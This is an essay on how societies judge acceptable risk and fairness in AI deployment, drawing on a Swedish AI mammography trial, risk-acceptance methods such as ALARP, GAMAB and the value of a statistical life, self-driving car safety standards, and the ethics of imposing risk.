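# Acceptable Risk, Justice and Fairness in AI Deployment: Why Answers Differ and How Societies Can Decide

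## Which questions about deploying AI are questions of value

Deploying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means using it on real people and real tasks. A hospital deploys one when its doctors start using it to read X-rays, and a company deploys one when it opens a chatbot to the public. Whoever makes such a decision needs to know how often the system errs, whom the errors hurt, and what would happen without it. The decision also depends on normative questions, which are about what people ought to do or value. Facts inform the answers to these questions but do not settle them. Almost every deployment raises the questions of how much risk is acceptable and how to share the benefits and harms justly or fairly.

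Philosophers usually trace the distinction between facts and values to David Hume, who complained around 1740 that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Later critics, including Hilary Putnam, objected that a single word often both describes and evaluates. Calling an act cruel, for example, both describes and condemns it, and "harm" and "safe" work in much the same way. This is a good reason to doubt that every sentence can be classified as either fact or value. It does not show that measurement can replace judgment, and in a carefully run study one can often see where measurement ends and judgment begins.

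### A trial of AI in breast screening

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular mammography, and two radiologists normally read each woman's images, but breast radiologists are scarce. In the MASAI trial, researchers in southern Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either this double reading or an AI-supported procedure. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023). The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The readers could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images. Radiologists still decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

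*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of cancers found at screening, recalls, false alarms (recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer) and readings. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. Measuring it took two more years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the result, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the raw counts.

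| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalls minus cancers) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found more cancers, raised about the same number of false alarms and did 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers was small enough that chance could explain it. These are factual findings, and a sceptic can challenge them on factual grounds. The trial used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one reading unit with mostly experienced staff, so the results may not carry over to a clinic that differs on all three.

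### What the trial could not settle

Lång and colleagues chose a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. They therefore had to decide before the study began how many more cancers the AI procedure could miss and still be acceptable. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, "considering the interplay of screen-reading workload and the number of interval cancers". This means they were prepared to accept some additional interval cancers in exchange for saving radiologists' time.

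By a rough calculation from the rate in the standard group, the 20% margin allowed about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. The AI procedure saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women, or some 1,800 hours of work at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Nobody had to accept more cancers to save that work, since the AI group had fewer interval cancers, but the margin still affected whether the procedure passed. Gommers and colleagues put the ratio of the two interval cancer rates at 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The procedure passed because 18% is below the 20% margin, and with a margin of 15% it would have failed on the same data. A larger trial could narrow the interval, but its results could not determine whether the margin should be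 15% or 20%.

The trial also raises the question of how many needless treatments are acceptable in exchange for an earlier diagnosis. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers (ones that have not grown into the surrounding tissue), compared with 45 in the standard group. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, and doctors cannot tell at diagnosis which ones. Cost matters too. Before the final results were in, HTA syd, a unit that assesses medical methods for the health service in southern Sweden, found in *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024) that AI support saved no money in any scenario it examined and probably raised costs in the short term. HTA syd keeps facts apart from decisions by grading the evidence and setting out the ethical issues without making recommendations.

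Questions of fact are never completely separate from questions of value, because choosing what to count also depends on values. None of the studies that HTA syd reviewed had measured quality of life or deaths from breast cancer. Researchers can count readings within weeks, but an effect on mortality takes many years to appear. A decision-maker who relies on the available numbers will therefore tend to give weight to whatever researchers found practical to measure.

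### Why "safe" contains a value judgment

Engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10 people and a one-in-a-million chance of one that kills 10,000 both come to 0.01 expected deaths, but many people would not consider them equally bad. Somebody also has to decide how to compare the severity of different harms, such as how much worse a late diagnosis is than a needless biopsy.

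No useful technology reduces risk to zero. In the Swedish trial, there were still 93 interval cancers when two radiologists worked without AI. Safety engineers therefore do not use "safe" to mean free of risk. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", in the tradition of William Lowrance's 1976 book *Of Acceptable Risk*. Calling a risk "unacceptable" is a value judgment. Habli describes acceptability as "a complex social notion not a technical one" and says we must ask to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what else. An engineer who declares a system safe thus makes a claim about the size of a risk, which engineering training gives them the authority to make, and a further claim that people ought to accept it.

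For an interim check on the first 80,000 women, the Swedish researchers set the lowest acceptable limit for safety at more than 3 cancers found per 1,000 women screened. The existing programme found about 5, so a procedure that missed a third of the cancers normally found at screening would still have passed. The AI group reached 6.1 per 1,000 and would have passed a much stricter limit. The choice of limit was a value judgment, but it did not affect this result, whereas the choice of the 20% margin did decide the result. Much of the practical skill in reading a safety claim is telling whether a value judgment decided the result.

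### Concepts, conceptions and lasting dispute

People who disagree about whether something is fair usually share a general idea of fairness but differ about what it requires. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls called the shared idea a concept and each particular account of what it requires a conception, a distinction he took from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. On Rawls's version, everyone can agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, while disagreeing about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

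Breast screening offers a small example. In the interim analysis, 92% of the women in the AI group had one reader where they would otherwise have had two. One could call that unfair to them, on the ground that a public programme owes every woman the same scrutiny. One could also call it fairer than the old system, because it directs attention to those most likely to need it: radiologists found 72 cancers per 1,000 women in the double-read group and 1 per 1,000 in the single-read group. Both sides want like cases to receive like treatment. They differ over whether two women with different risk scores are like cases. (Theories of justice and statistical measures of fairness develop such conceptions much further.)

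The British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956, in "Essentially Contested Concepts", that for some concepts this kind of dispute never ends, and that it belongs to their proper use. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. He gave seven conditions, of which the first four describe the concept itself:

- It is appraisive: to apply it is to credit something with a valued achievement.
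- The achievement is internally complex, with several parts.
- People can rank the parts differently and so describe the whole differently.
- It is open, so that new circumstances can change what counts as an instance.

The fifth is that each party knows that others contest its use of the concept and defends that use against theirs. Gallie added two more to distinguish a contested concept from a merely confused one. The parties must all acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

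"Fair" and "safe" meet the first five conditions without much trouble, but the requirement of an exemplar is harder to meet. Admirers of democracy can point to a tradition of popular revolutions, whereas there is no single fair institution or safe machine that all sides revere. This may matter little, because a shared concept in Rawls's sense also does much to keep the parties on one subject.

The length of a dispute does not alone show that it has no right answer. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years and was true throughout. But mathematicians agreed all that time about what a proof would look like, whereas the parties to a dispute about justice often disagree about what would settle it. That difference makes Gallie's view more plausible without establishing it. In his 1996 essay "Objectivity and Truth", the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished being uncertain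 which answer is right from holding that no answer is right. He argued that the second position is a substantive claim that needs its own argument, and that a lack of decisive arguments for any answer does not establish it. Even on Gallie's view, respectable arguments and evidence sustain such disputes, and an argument can give a particular person good reason to change sides, although no general principle determines which side is right.

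Persistent disagreement among informed people is evidence that a question is hard, but it leaves open whether the question has a correct answer. A health service has to choose a screening policy before that is settled. It can still rule some policies out. For example, a policy that ignored missed cancers altogether would fail on every serious conception of safety.

### Where disagreements come from

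Quarrels over a deployment often look like clashes of values when they are something else, so it helps to separate four sources.

People may disagree about the facts. One radiologist expects the additional in situ cancers to level off in later screening rounds, another expects a lasting rise in overdiagnosis, and further follow-up could prove one of them wrong. Lay people may also lack the facts. The Canadian review *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* summarises a survey of 803 people in the Netherlands and Australia. At least half said they would always attend screening even if it produced six overdiagnosed cancers for every death avoided, but only a third could pick out the correct definition of overdiagnosis. It is hard to know how many would still say this after a clear explanation.

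People may rank values differently while agreeing on the facts. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) asked 802 Australians of screening age to choose repeatedly between hypothetical programmes that used AI in different ways. Accuracy mattered most to 40% of them, 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% were concerned about it. All respondents saw the same stated accuracy figures, so differences in that information cannot explain the split, though differences in trust might. Estimates of how many false alarms people will accept per life saved vary even more. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* cites one estimate of about 48 for breast screening, and another study in which 63% of respondents thought 500 or more reasonable. The studies used different methods, and some of the gap surely comes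 from how the researchers put the question.

Some people object less to a decision than to who made it. HTA syd remarks that individual women might well weigh missed cancers against false alarms differently from the health service, which raises the question of whose judgement should count. In the Swedish trial, women received information with their invitations and could opt out, and an ethics authority waived written consent. In the interim analysis, 127 of 80,160 women had declined. Elsewhere, expert panels take the lead. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, in a version printed in July 2026, suggest using AI to support two readers and suggest against single reading with AI, both on evidence of very low certainty. These two suggestions are undated and may predate the final Swedish results. Meanwhile, according to Lund University, many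 Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. A person could think either policy medically sensible and still object that the wrong body chose it.

The remaining source is vague language, and here technical people often hope for a cure.

### Why formal definitions do not remove vagueness

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a numerical definition alone cannot resolve the vagueness of a word like "safe". They start from the old puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed one at a time. They then pair each of three philosophical answers with a way of building or governing AI.

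Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp boundary but that we do not know where it lies. Dobbe and colleagues see this attitude in projects that treat human preferences as unknowns a machine can learn by watching behaviour. They object that some behaviour is hard to observe, and that observing it may require surveillance people have reason to refuse. Ontic incomparabilists hold that even complete knowledge of the world would not yield a boundary. Dobbe and colleagues compare this view to the belief that human values are too varied for any one scheme, which typically leads people to reject a system outright. They doubt that refusal alone can lead to anything more just. Semantic indeterminists say that a community's usage fixes the boundary, so different communities may draw it in different places. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with the many mathematical definitions of fairness, and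 object that choosing one only passes the disagreement on to designers or the people affected.

Dobbe and colleagues call the remaining questions hard choices, a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are "on a par" when they matter about equally and differ in kind, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. More data will not settle a choice between them. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to bring these choices to the people affected, and to treat dissent as information about what is wrong with the specification.

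The pairings are loose. An engineer can build a system that learns preferences without believing in sharp boundaries, and the paper calls epistemicism controversial without refuting it. The practical argument holds despite both objections, because even if a true boundary between safe and unsafe exists, no instrument detects it, and somebody has to draw a line. Formal definition still helps. When the Swedish researchers wrote down "more than 3 per 1,000", they moved the vagueness from the word "safe" to the choice of 3, which other people could see and dispute.

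### Why careful people still differ

Rawls thought people would disagree even if they had the same evidence, defined their terms and argued in good faith. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he called the reasons the "burdens of judgment". The evidence is complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter can weigh them differently. Concepts have vague boundaries, so people must interpret them. People's life experiences shape how they assess evidence and values, and these experiences vary greatly in a modern society. A woman whose cancer surfaced between two screenings and a radiologist with a backlog of unread images bring different experiences to the 20% margin. There are often strong considerations of different kinds on both sides. No set of institutions can accommodate every value, so a society must choose among them and give something up.

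People can disagree for these reasons without being stupid, selfish or ill-informed. This doesn't make all opinions equally good, because the burdens explain disagreement only among people who have thought a question through.

Rawls used the idea mainly to explain why citizens differ about religion and the good life, but he hoped they could still agree on the basic terms of justice. Jeremy Waldron replied in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that the same burdens apply to judgments about justice itself. The mammography case supports Waldron's view. Two people can share a religion and a picture of the good life and still disagree about how many late diagnoses would be acceptable to save 1,800 hours of a radiologist's time, particularly when the radiologist might spend those hours on other patients.

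## How a level of acceptable risk is calculated

Since the 1960s, engineers, psychologists, economists and regulators have developed several methods for setting a level of acceptable risk. A level is acceptable if those entitled to decide judge it tolerable, given the benefits and the alternatives. Each method turns facts about deaths, costs or opinions into a number or a verdict. Each also requires a value judgment, at a step that differs between methods.

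### What people already tolerate

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" in *Science*. He reasoned that a society learns by trial and error how much risk to accept for a given benefit, so he could infer its preferences from accident records. For each of several activities, he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and plotted them against the estimated yearly benefit per person in dollars. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of hunting or skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, and they seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

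In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) repeated the analysis on Starr's data and found that little of the mathematics was supported. Part of the evidence for the cube rule came from miners' wages. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, to isolate the pay for danger, the relation became roughly a straight line. The curve for involuntary risks had four points, but the position of one, natural hazards, was arbitrary because Starr had assigned it no benefit. The other three points gave a sixth-power rule. The fitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks crossed, so the ratio between them depended on the level of benefit at which it was measured. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, and Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gave about $100. They accepted that people care about having control over a risk and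 being able to avoid it, but did not accept that the data could measure how much difference this makes. Starr had included caveats that many who cited him left out.

This method assumes that if people have tolerated a level of risk, it is fair to ask them to tolerate it. That is a value judgment, and better data would not remove it. A miner may accept a dangerous pit because nobody told him the odds or because there is no other work nearby. Classifying risks as voluntary or involuntary also takes judgment. Starr's curve for involuntary risks included motor vehicles and commercial aviation, although most airline passengers choose to fly.

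### What people say they will accept

The alternative is to ask people what level of risk they find acceptable. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands for "How Safe Is Safe Enough?". Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in "What makes risk acceptable?", repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013, and dropped eight who had not read the instructions.

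Respondents considered 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Some rated how risky each was, giving the least risky item a 10 and scaling the rest against it. Others rated the benefits in the same way. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives the acceptable level. Motor vehicles, for example, scored 50 for risk, and the people who rated risk wanted them about eight times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6. For commercial aviation the factor was 0.7, so the same people would have tolerated somewhat more risk than there was.

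Respondents also rated each item's risk on nine scales, including how voluntary, new and controllable it was. In 1978 the ratings had fallen along two main dimensions. Dread risk covered hazards that are catastrophic, almost certainly fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risk covered hazards that are new, involuntary, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. These dimensions help explain why nuclear power can feel more dangerous than driving, which kills far more people. By 2013 people's ranking of the risks had hardly changed, but dread had become more influential.

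Fox-Glassman and Weber also measured how much respondents agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.37 on how risky the items were, but only 0.28 in one group and 0.21 in the other on how much safer they should be. Averages can therefore hide a lot of disagreement. For example, people gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, and a factor close to 1 for how much safer they should be. That could mean that nearly everyone accepts the present risk, or that some people want far more safety and others would allow more risk.

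Someone has to decide whose survey answers to collect, how to combine them, and whether dread should count. Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argued in *Risk within Reason* (1990) that society overreacts to unlikely but vivid risks and to risks from frontier technologies, while it neglects ordinary ones such as cars and diet. If they are right, a regulator that follows the survey answers will spend money where it saves few lives. But a regulator that corrects the answers has decided that dread is an error rather than a good reason to find a risk less acceptable, and no survey can establish that.

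### A money value per death avoided

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a safety measure with the money value of the harm it prevents. For deaths, economists use the "value of a statistical life". The US Coast Guard explains that a value of $13.2 million means that people would pay about $132 each to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, not that any particular person's life has that price. If 100,000 people did so, they would pay $13.2 million in total and could expect to avoid one death.

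The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose values it updated in March 2026. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Great Britain, uses a much lower figure. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is for the loss of life and the rest for lost output and other financial costs.

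Higher average incomes in America explain only part of the gap. The American figure is based on studies of how much more workers earn in deadlier jobs, which is again revealed preference, while the human-cost part of the British figure is based on 1990s surveys about road safety. Using either figure therefore already involves a choice between Starr's approach and Fischhoff's.

Suppose that a safeguard for an AI system with 10 million users costs $50 million a year and cuts each user's yearly risk of death by one in a million. It prevents 10 expected deaths a year, at $5 million each. By the American value, the benefit is $142 million, so the safeguard passes easily. It fails by the British value of £2,264,000 per death prevented, which is about $2.9 million at an illustrative rate of $1.30 to the pound. The pound would have to be worth more than $2.21 for the safeguard to pass.

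Analysts also decide which benefits to count. In its final rule on power plant turbines in January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone (GBH, 2026). Its analysis of a stricter version proposed in 2024 had valued the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The agency said its old figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026). Viscusi, who helped develop the government's system for valuing health risks, told Carrier Management (2026) that a value of zero for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

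The EPA may well be right that its estimates were less certain than they looked. But uncertainty is a reason to give a wide range, and if an analysis counts costs in dollars and leaves out the deaths, its total treats them as worth nothing. The Coast Guard tells its economists not to let quantified costs and benefits alone decide whether a regulation is justified. HSE likewise forbids companies to rest a safety case on cost-benefit analysis alone. (Adding up small risks to many people also raises moral objections, whatever the price.)

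### At least as good as what exists

French railway engineers use a rule known as GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. Engineers compare the accident record of the old system with a forecast for the new one, which then passes or fails. They don't have to put a price on a life or survey people about how much risk is tolerable in the abstract. The rationale is that the public has lived with the old system, and the new one will be no more dangerous overall.

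The word "overall" allows trade-offs. A driverless metro could pass if it made passengers safer but track workers somewhat less safe, and whether that is acceptable depends on what one thinks the workers are owed. The choice of comparison matters just as much, because a new line measured against the newest line in the network faces a stricter test than one measured against the average. The rule also carries over any flaws in the old system, including injustice in who got hurt, and it cannot be applied to a technology that has no predecessor.

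GAMAB resembles the idea of marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. If developers compare each new AI model with the models already available, every release can look harmless while the total risk grows. GAMAB limits this growth because each new system must be at least as safe as the old one, so improvements accumulate. This works only if somebody keeps the baseline from becoming less safe.

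### Tolerability bands and ALARP

HSE combines several of these methods. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever their benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. Risks in the middle band are tolerable, meaning that people put up with them for their benefits, provided that whoever creates them keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions. HSE first published the framework in 1988 and still relies on it, with its principles unchanged.

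The boundaries are easy to misquote because their units differ. The table sets them beside the American limit for aircraft.

| Limit | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, unacceptable for the public | 1 in 10,000 | One person's risk of death per year |
| HSE, unacceptable for workers | 1 in 1,000 | One person's risk of death per year |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | One person's risk of death per year |
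| HSE, major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | Yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more |
| US aviation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the British limits for the public "per plant-year", but HSE states them per person. A plant that exposed each of 100,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000 would stay within the individual limit and kill five of them a year on average. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) lists adjusting the individual limit for the number of people exposed among the common errors.

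HSE says it chose one in a million because that is tiny beside the background risk of death, about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime, and comparable to the risk people accept from gas and electricity. It based its criterion for large accidents on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. Both criteria rest on revealed preferences of a sort, in the second case those of ministers. Cost also matters. For new housing near a chemical plant, HSE advises against building where the yearly risk exceeds 10 in a million, which is ten times stricter than its limit for the public. It explains that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, whereas making existing sites safer can cost a great deal.

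HSE says the upper limits rarely affect decisions in practice. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports 0.37 deaths per 100,000 British workers in 2025/26, or about 1 in 270,000, which is far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often matters more than the calculated risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low.

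The acceptable level of risk therefore depends mostly on ALARP. The term's legal meaning comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. Under that ruling, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", so a measure can be compulsory even when the sacrifice exceeds the benefit.

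Neither the courts nor HSE has set how far costs may exceed benefits, but HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis include rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Costs may be up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public, and 10 times for high risks to the public. The safeguard that failed at the British value costs about 1.7 times its benefits at $1.30 to the pound, so it passes with a factor of 2, and a British regulator could require it. These factors reflect a judgment that safety should get the benefit of the doubt and that people at high risk have a stronger claim to protection than people at low risk, a priority that plain cost-benefit analysis does not give them.

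### One in a billion

The aviation limit looks far stricter than the British ones. Koessler and colleagues trace it to guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration issued in 1988, and European guidance explains the reasoning. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Engineers wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight-hours.

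The famous number therefore comes from taking the existing system's risk as the standard, much as GAMAB does, and dividing it by an assumed 100 conditions. Someone who flies 100 hours a year on an aircraft with 100 such conditions, all at the limit, would run a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is in the middle of HSE's tolerable band. The value judgment was that the safety record at the time was good enough to serve as the standard. The assumption of 100 conditions was an engineering convenience.

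### How safe a self-driving car should be

All these methods require an estimate of probability. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) still highly unreliable. The methods can be applied directly to self-driving cars because crashes are common enough to count.

Ordinary road traffic provides the baseline for self-driving cars. Highways Magazine reports 1,538 deaths on British roads in 2025. In a population of about 68 million, that is a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 44,000 per person, well inside HSE's tolerable band. A follower of Starr could accept the same number of deaths from a self-driving fleet, or could demand a much lower figure because passengers have given up control and pedestrians never chose the technology. In France, a 2021 decree extends the country's comparative rule to automated road transport systems,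 which must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing services.

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers. In a 2019 article also called "How Safe Is Safe Enough", Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept traffic risks of various sizes. Some respondents judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be tolerated equally, and half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found in 2021 that part of this demand arises because most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only somewhat safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Many of them must be wrong about their own driving,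 but the reasoning is sound, because a car can be safer than the average driver and still less safe than a particular driver.

The average crash rate includes crashes by drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one serious crash per million miles, while dangerous drivers cover the other 10% and have ten per million. The average is 1.9. A self-driving car with a rate of 1.5 has 21% fewer serious crashes per mile than the average driver, but 50% more than a careful one. Serious crashes would fall by 21% if it replaced every driver, but rise by about 24% if it replaced only the careful ones.

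"Safer than the average driver" is a standard for total harm, so it permits a car that leaves a careful driver worse off as long as it prevents enough crashes elsewhere. "Safer than a careful driver" is based on what each person on the road may demand of anyone driving near them. British criminal courts already take this approach with human drivers. They judge a driver against what is expected of a competent and careful one, and having driven better than average is no defence.

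Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopts both standards. Ministers must write safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads become safer overall than they would otherwise be. Waiting for cars to meet the stricter standard can lead to more deaths overall. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled this choice in 2017. In most of their scenarios, allowing cars on the road when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives over the following decades than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, partly because the cars would improve with use. This will persuade people who care only about the total number of deaths, but those who believe that a person killed by a careless machine has been wronged will not think that lives saved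 elsewhere settle the matter.

The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with the records of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries. That reduction meets the fourfold to fivefold improvement in the Chinese survey, but not the hundredfold one.

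Comparing the cars with a careful driver is harder, because no database records crashes by how careful the driver was. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap. In 2022 Waymo's researchers made a more direct comparison by reconstructing a small set of fatal crashes in simulation and replacing one driver with a model of a human who is never impaired and never looks away. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and Waymo's system avoided 75%. On this evidence the cars also pass the stricter test, but by a much smaller margin, on few cases, and against an idealised driver that Waymo designed.

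It is even harder to show that a fleet causes fewer deaths. The United States has a little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even a fleet that killed nobody would need to drive roughly 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than average. It would need to drive much further to show that it was safer than a careful driver. Regulators who choose the stricter standard therefore also have to decide how much evidence to demand before they allow the driving that would produce it.

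## Why the same risk can be judged acceptable or not

Most ways of setting a safety level produce a single figure, such as deaths per year or dollars per death avoided. Risks with the same figure can still differ in who bears them, how likely any one person is to die, and whether the deaths happen all at once. Moral philosophers disagree about which of these differences matter, as three imaginary AI systems illustrate.

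A health chatbot advises 100 million people and exposes each of them, independently, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. A drug pump run by AI treats 1,000 patients, each with a one-in-ten risk of dying from its errors. A grid controller manages the electricity supply for 100 million people, with a one-in-a-million chance of a collapse that kills them all. Suppose the three bring equal benefits and the figures are reliable.

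| | Health chatbot | Drug pump | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 100 million | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Likely number of deaths | 70 to 130 | 70 to 130 | 0 |
| Worst case with a realistic chance | About 130 | About 130 | 100 million, at 1 in 1,000,000 |

### Adding up expected harm

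Expected-value reasoning multiplies the probability of each benefit and harm by its size, as engineers do for harms, and adds up the results. If every death counts the same, the three systems are equally bad. Most utilitarians, who judge acts by total well-being, reason this way, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses the same method.

Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two objections to judging risks by expected value. First, people may reasonably want to avoid large disasters more than in proportion to their size. They might prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, although the expected toll is twice as high. Second, they may want to spare any individual a very high risk. Expected value favours giving one person a 90% risk of death over giving 100 people a 1% risk each, because the expected toll is 0.9 deaths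 rather than 1. Someone worried about disasters will object most to the grid controller, and someone worried about individuals facing very high risks will object most to the drug pump.

These two concerns conflict. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that spreading a risk more equally can make multiple deaths more likely. Suppose a system will kill one of two people, and everyone knows which. Giving each of them an independent 50% risk instead looks fairer and keeps the expected number of deaths at one, but it creates a 25% chance that both die.

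A defender of expected value can add that a person who dies loses no less when others die too. If a catastrophe does further damage, such as destroying a country's institutions, the analyst can include that damage in the sum. This is a good answer for the grid controller but a weaker one for the drug pump, because the sum ignores who gains and who loses. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that such reasoning makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for one's own gain and exposing someone else to it.

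### Rights and consent

People have a right not to be killed, so perhaps they also have a right not to be put at risk by others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the risk of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing it no longer violates the right. If imposing any risk, however small, violates the right, then all three systems violate rights, but so does driving through a town. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024), Smith gives the example of making toast, which carries a tiny risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour.

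The obvious fix is to say that a risk violates someone's rights only if it exceeds a threshold. With a limit of, say, 1 in 10,000, only the drug pump violates anyone's rights. Nozick doubted that any such limit was principled, since stealing even a penny violates a right. A threshold also lets people avoid violating rights by spreading risk over more people, even when this makes harm more likely. In an example that Smith takes from David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his one neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. Using the river is more than 600 times as likely to hurt somebody, yet a threshold between those two figures would rule out only the pond. The chatbot would be allowed for the same reason.

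The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. Someone who takes a stranger's medicine in an emergency infringes the stranger's property right, but does not violate it if saving a life justifies the act. McCarthy uses this distinction to defend the strict right. On his view, all three systems infringe the rights of everyone exposed, and the question is whether the reasons for deploying them are good enough. Smith replies that this makes rights too easy to outweigh, since even a wish for toast would be enough.

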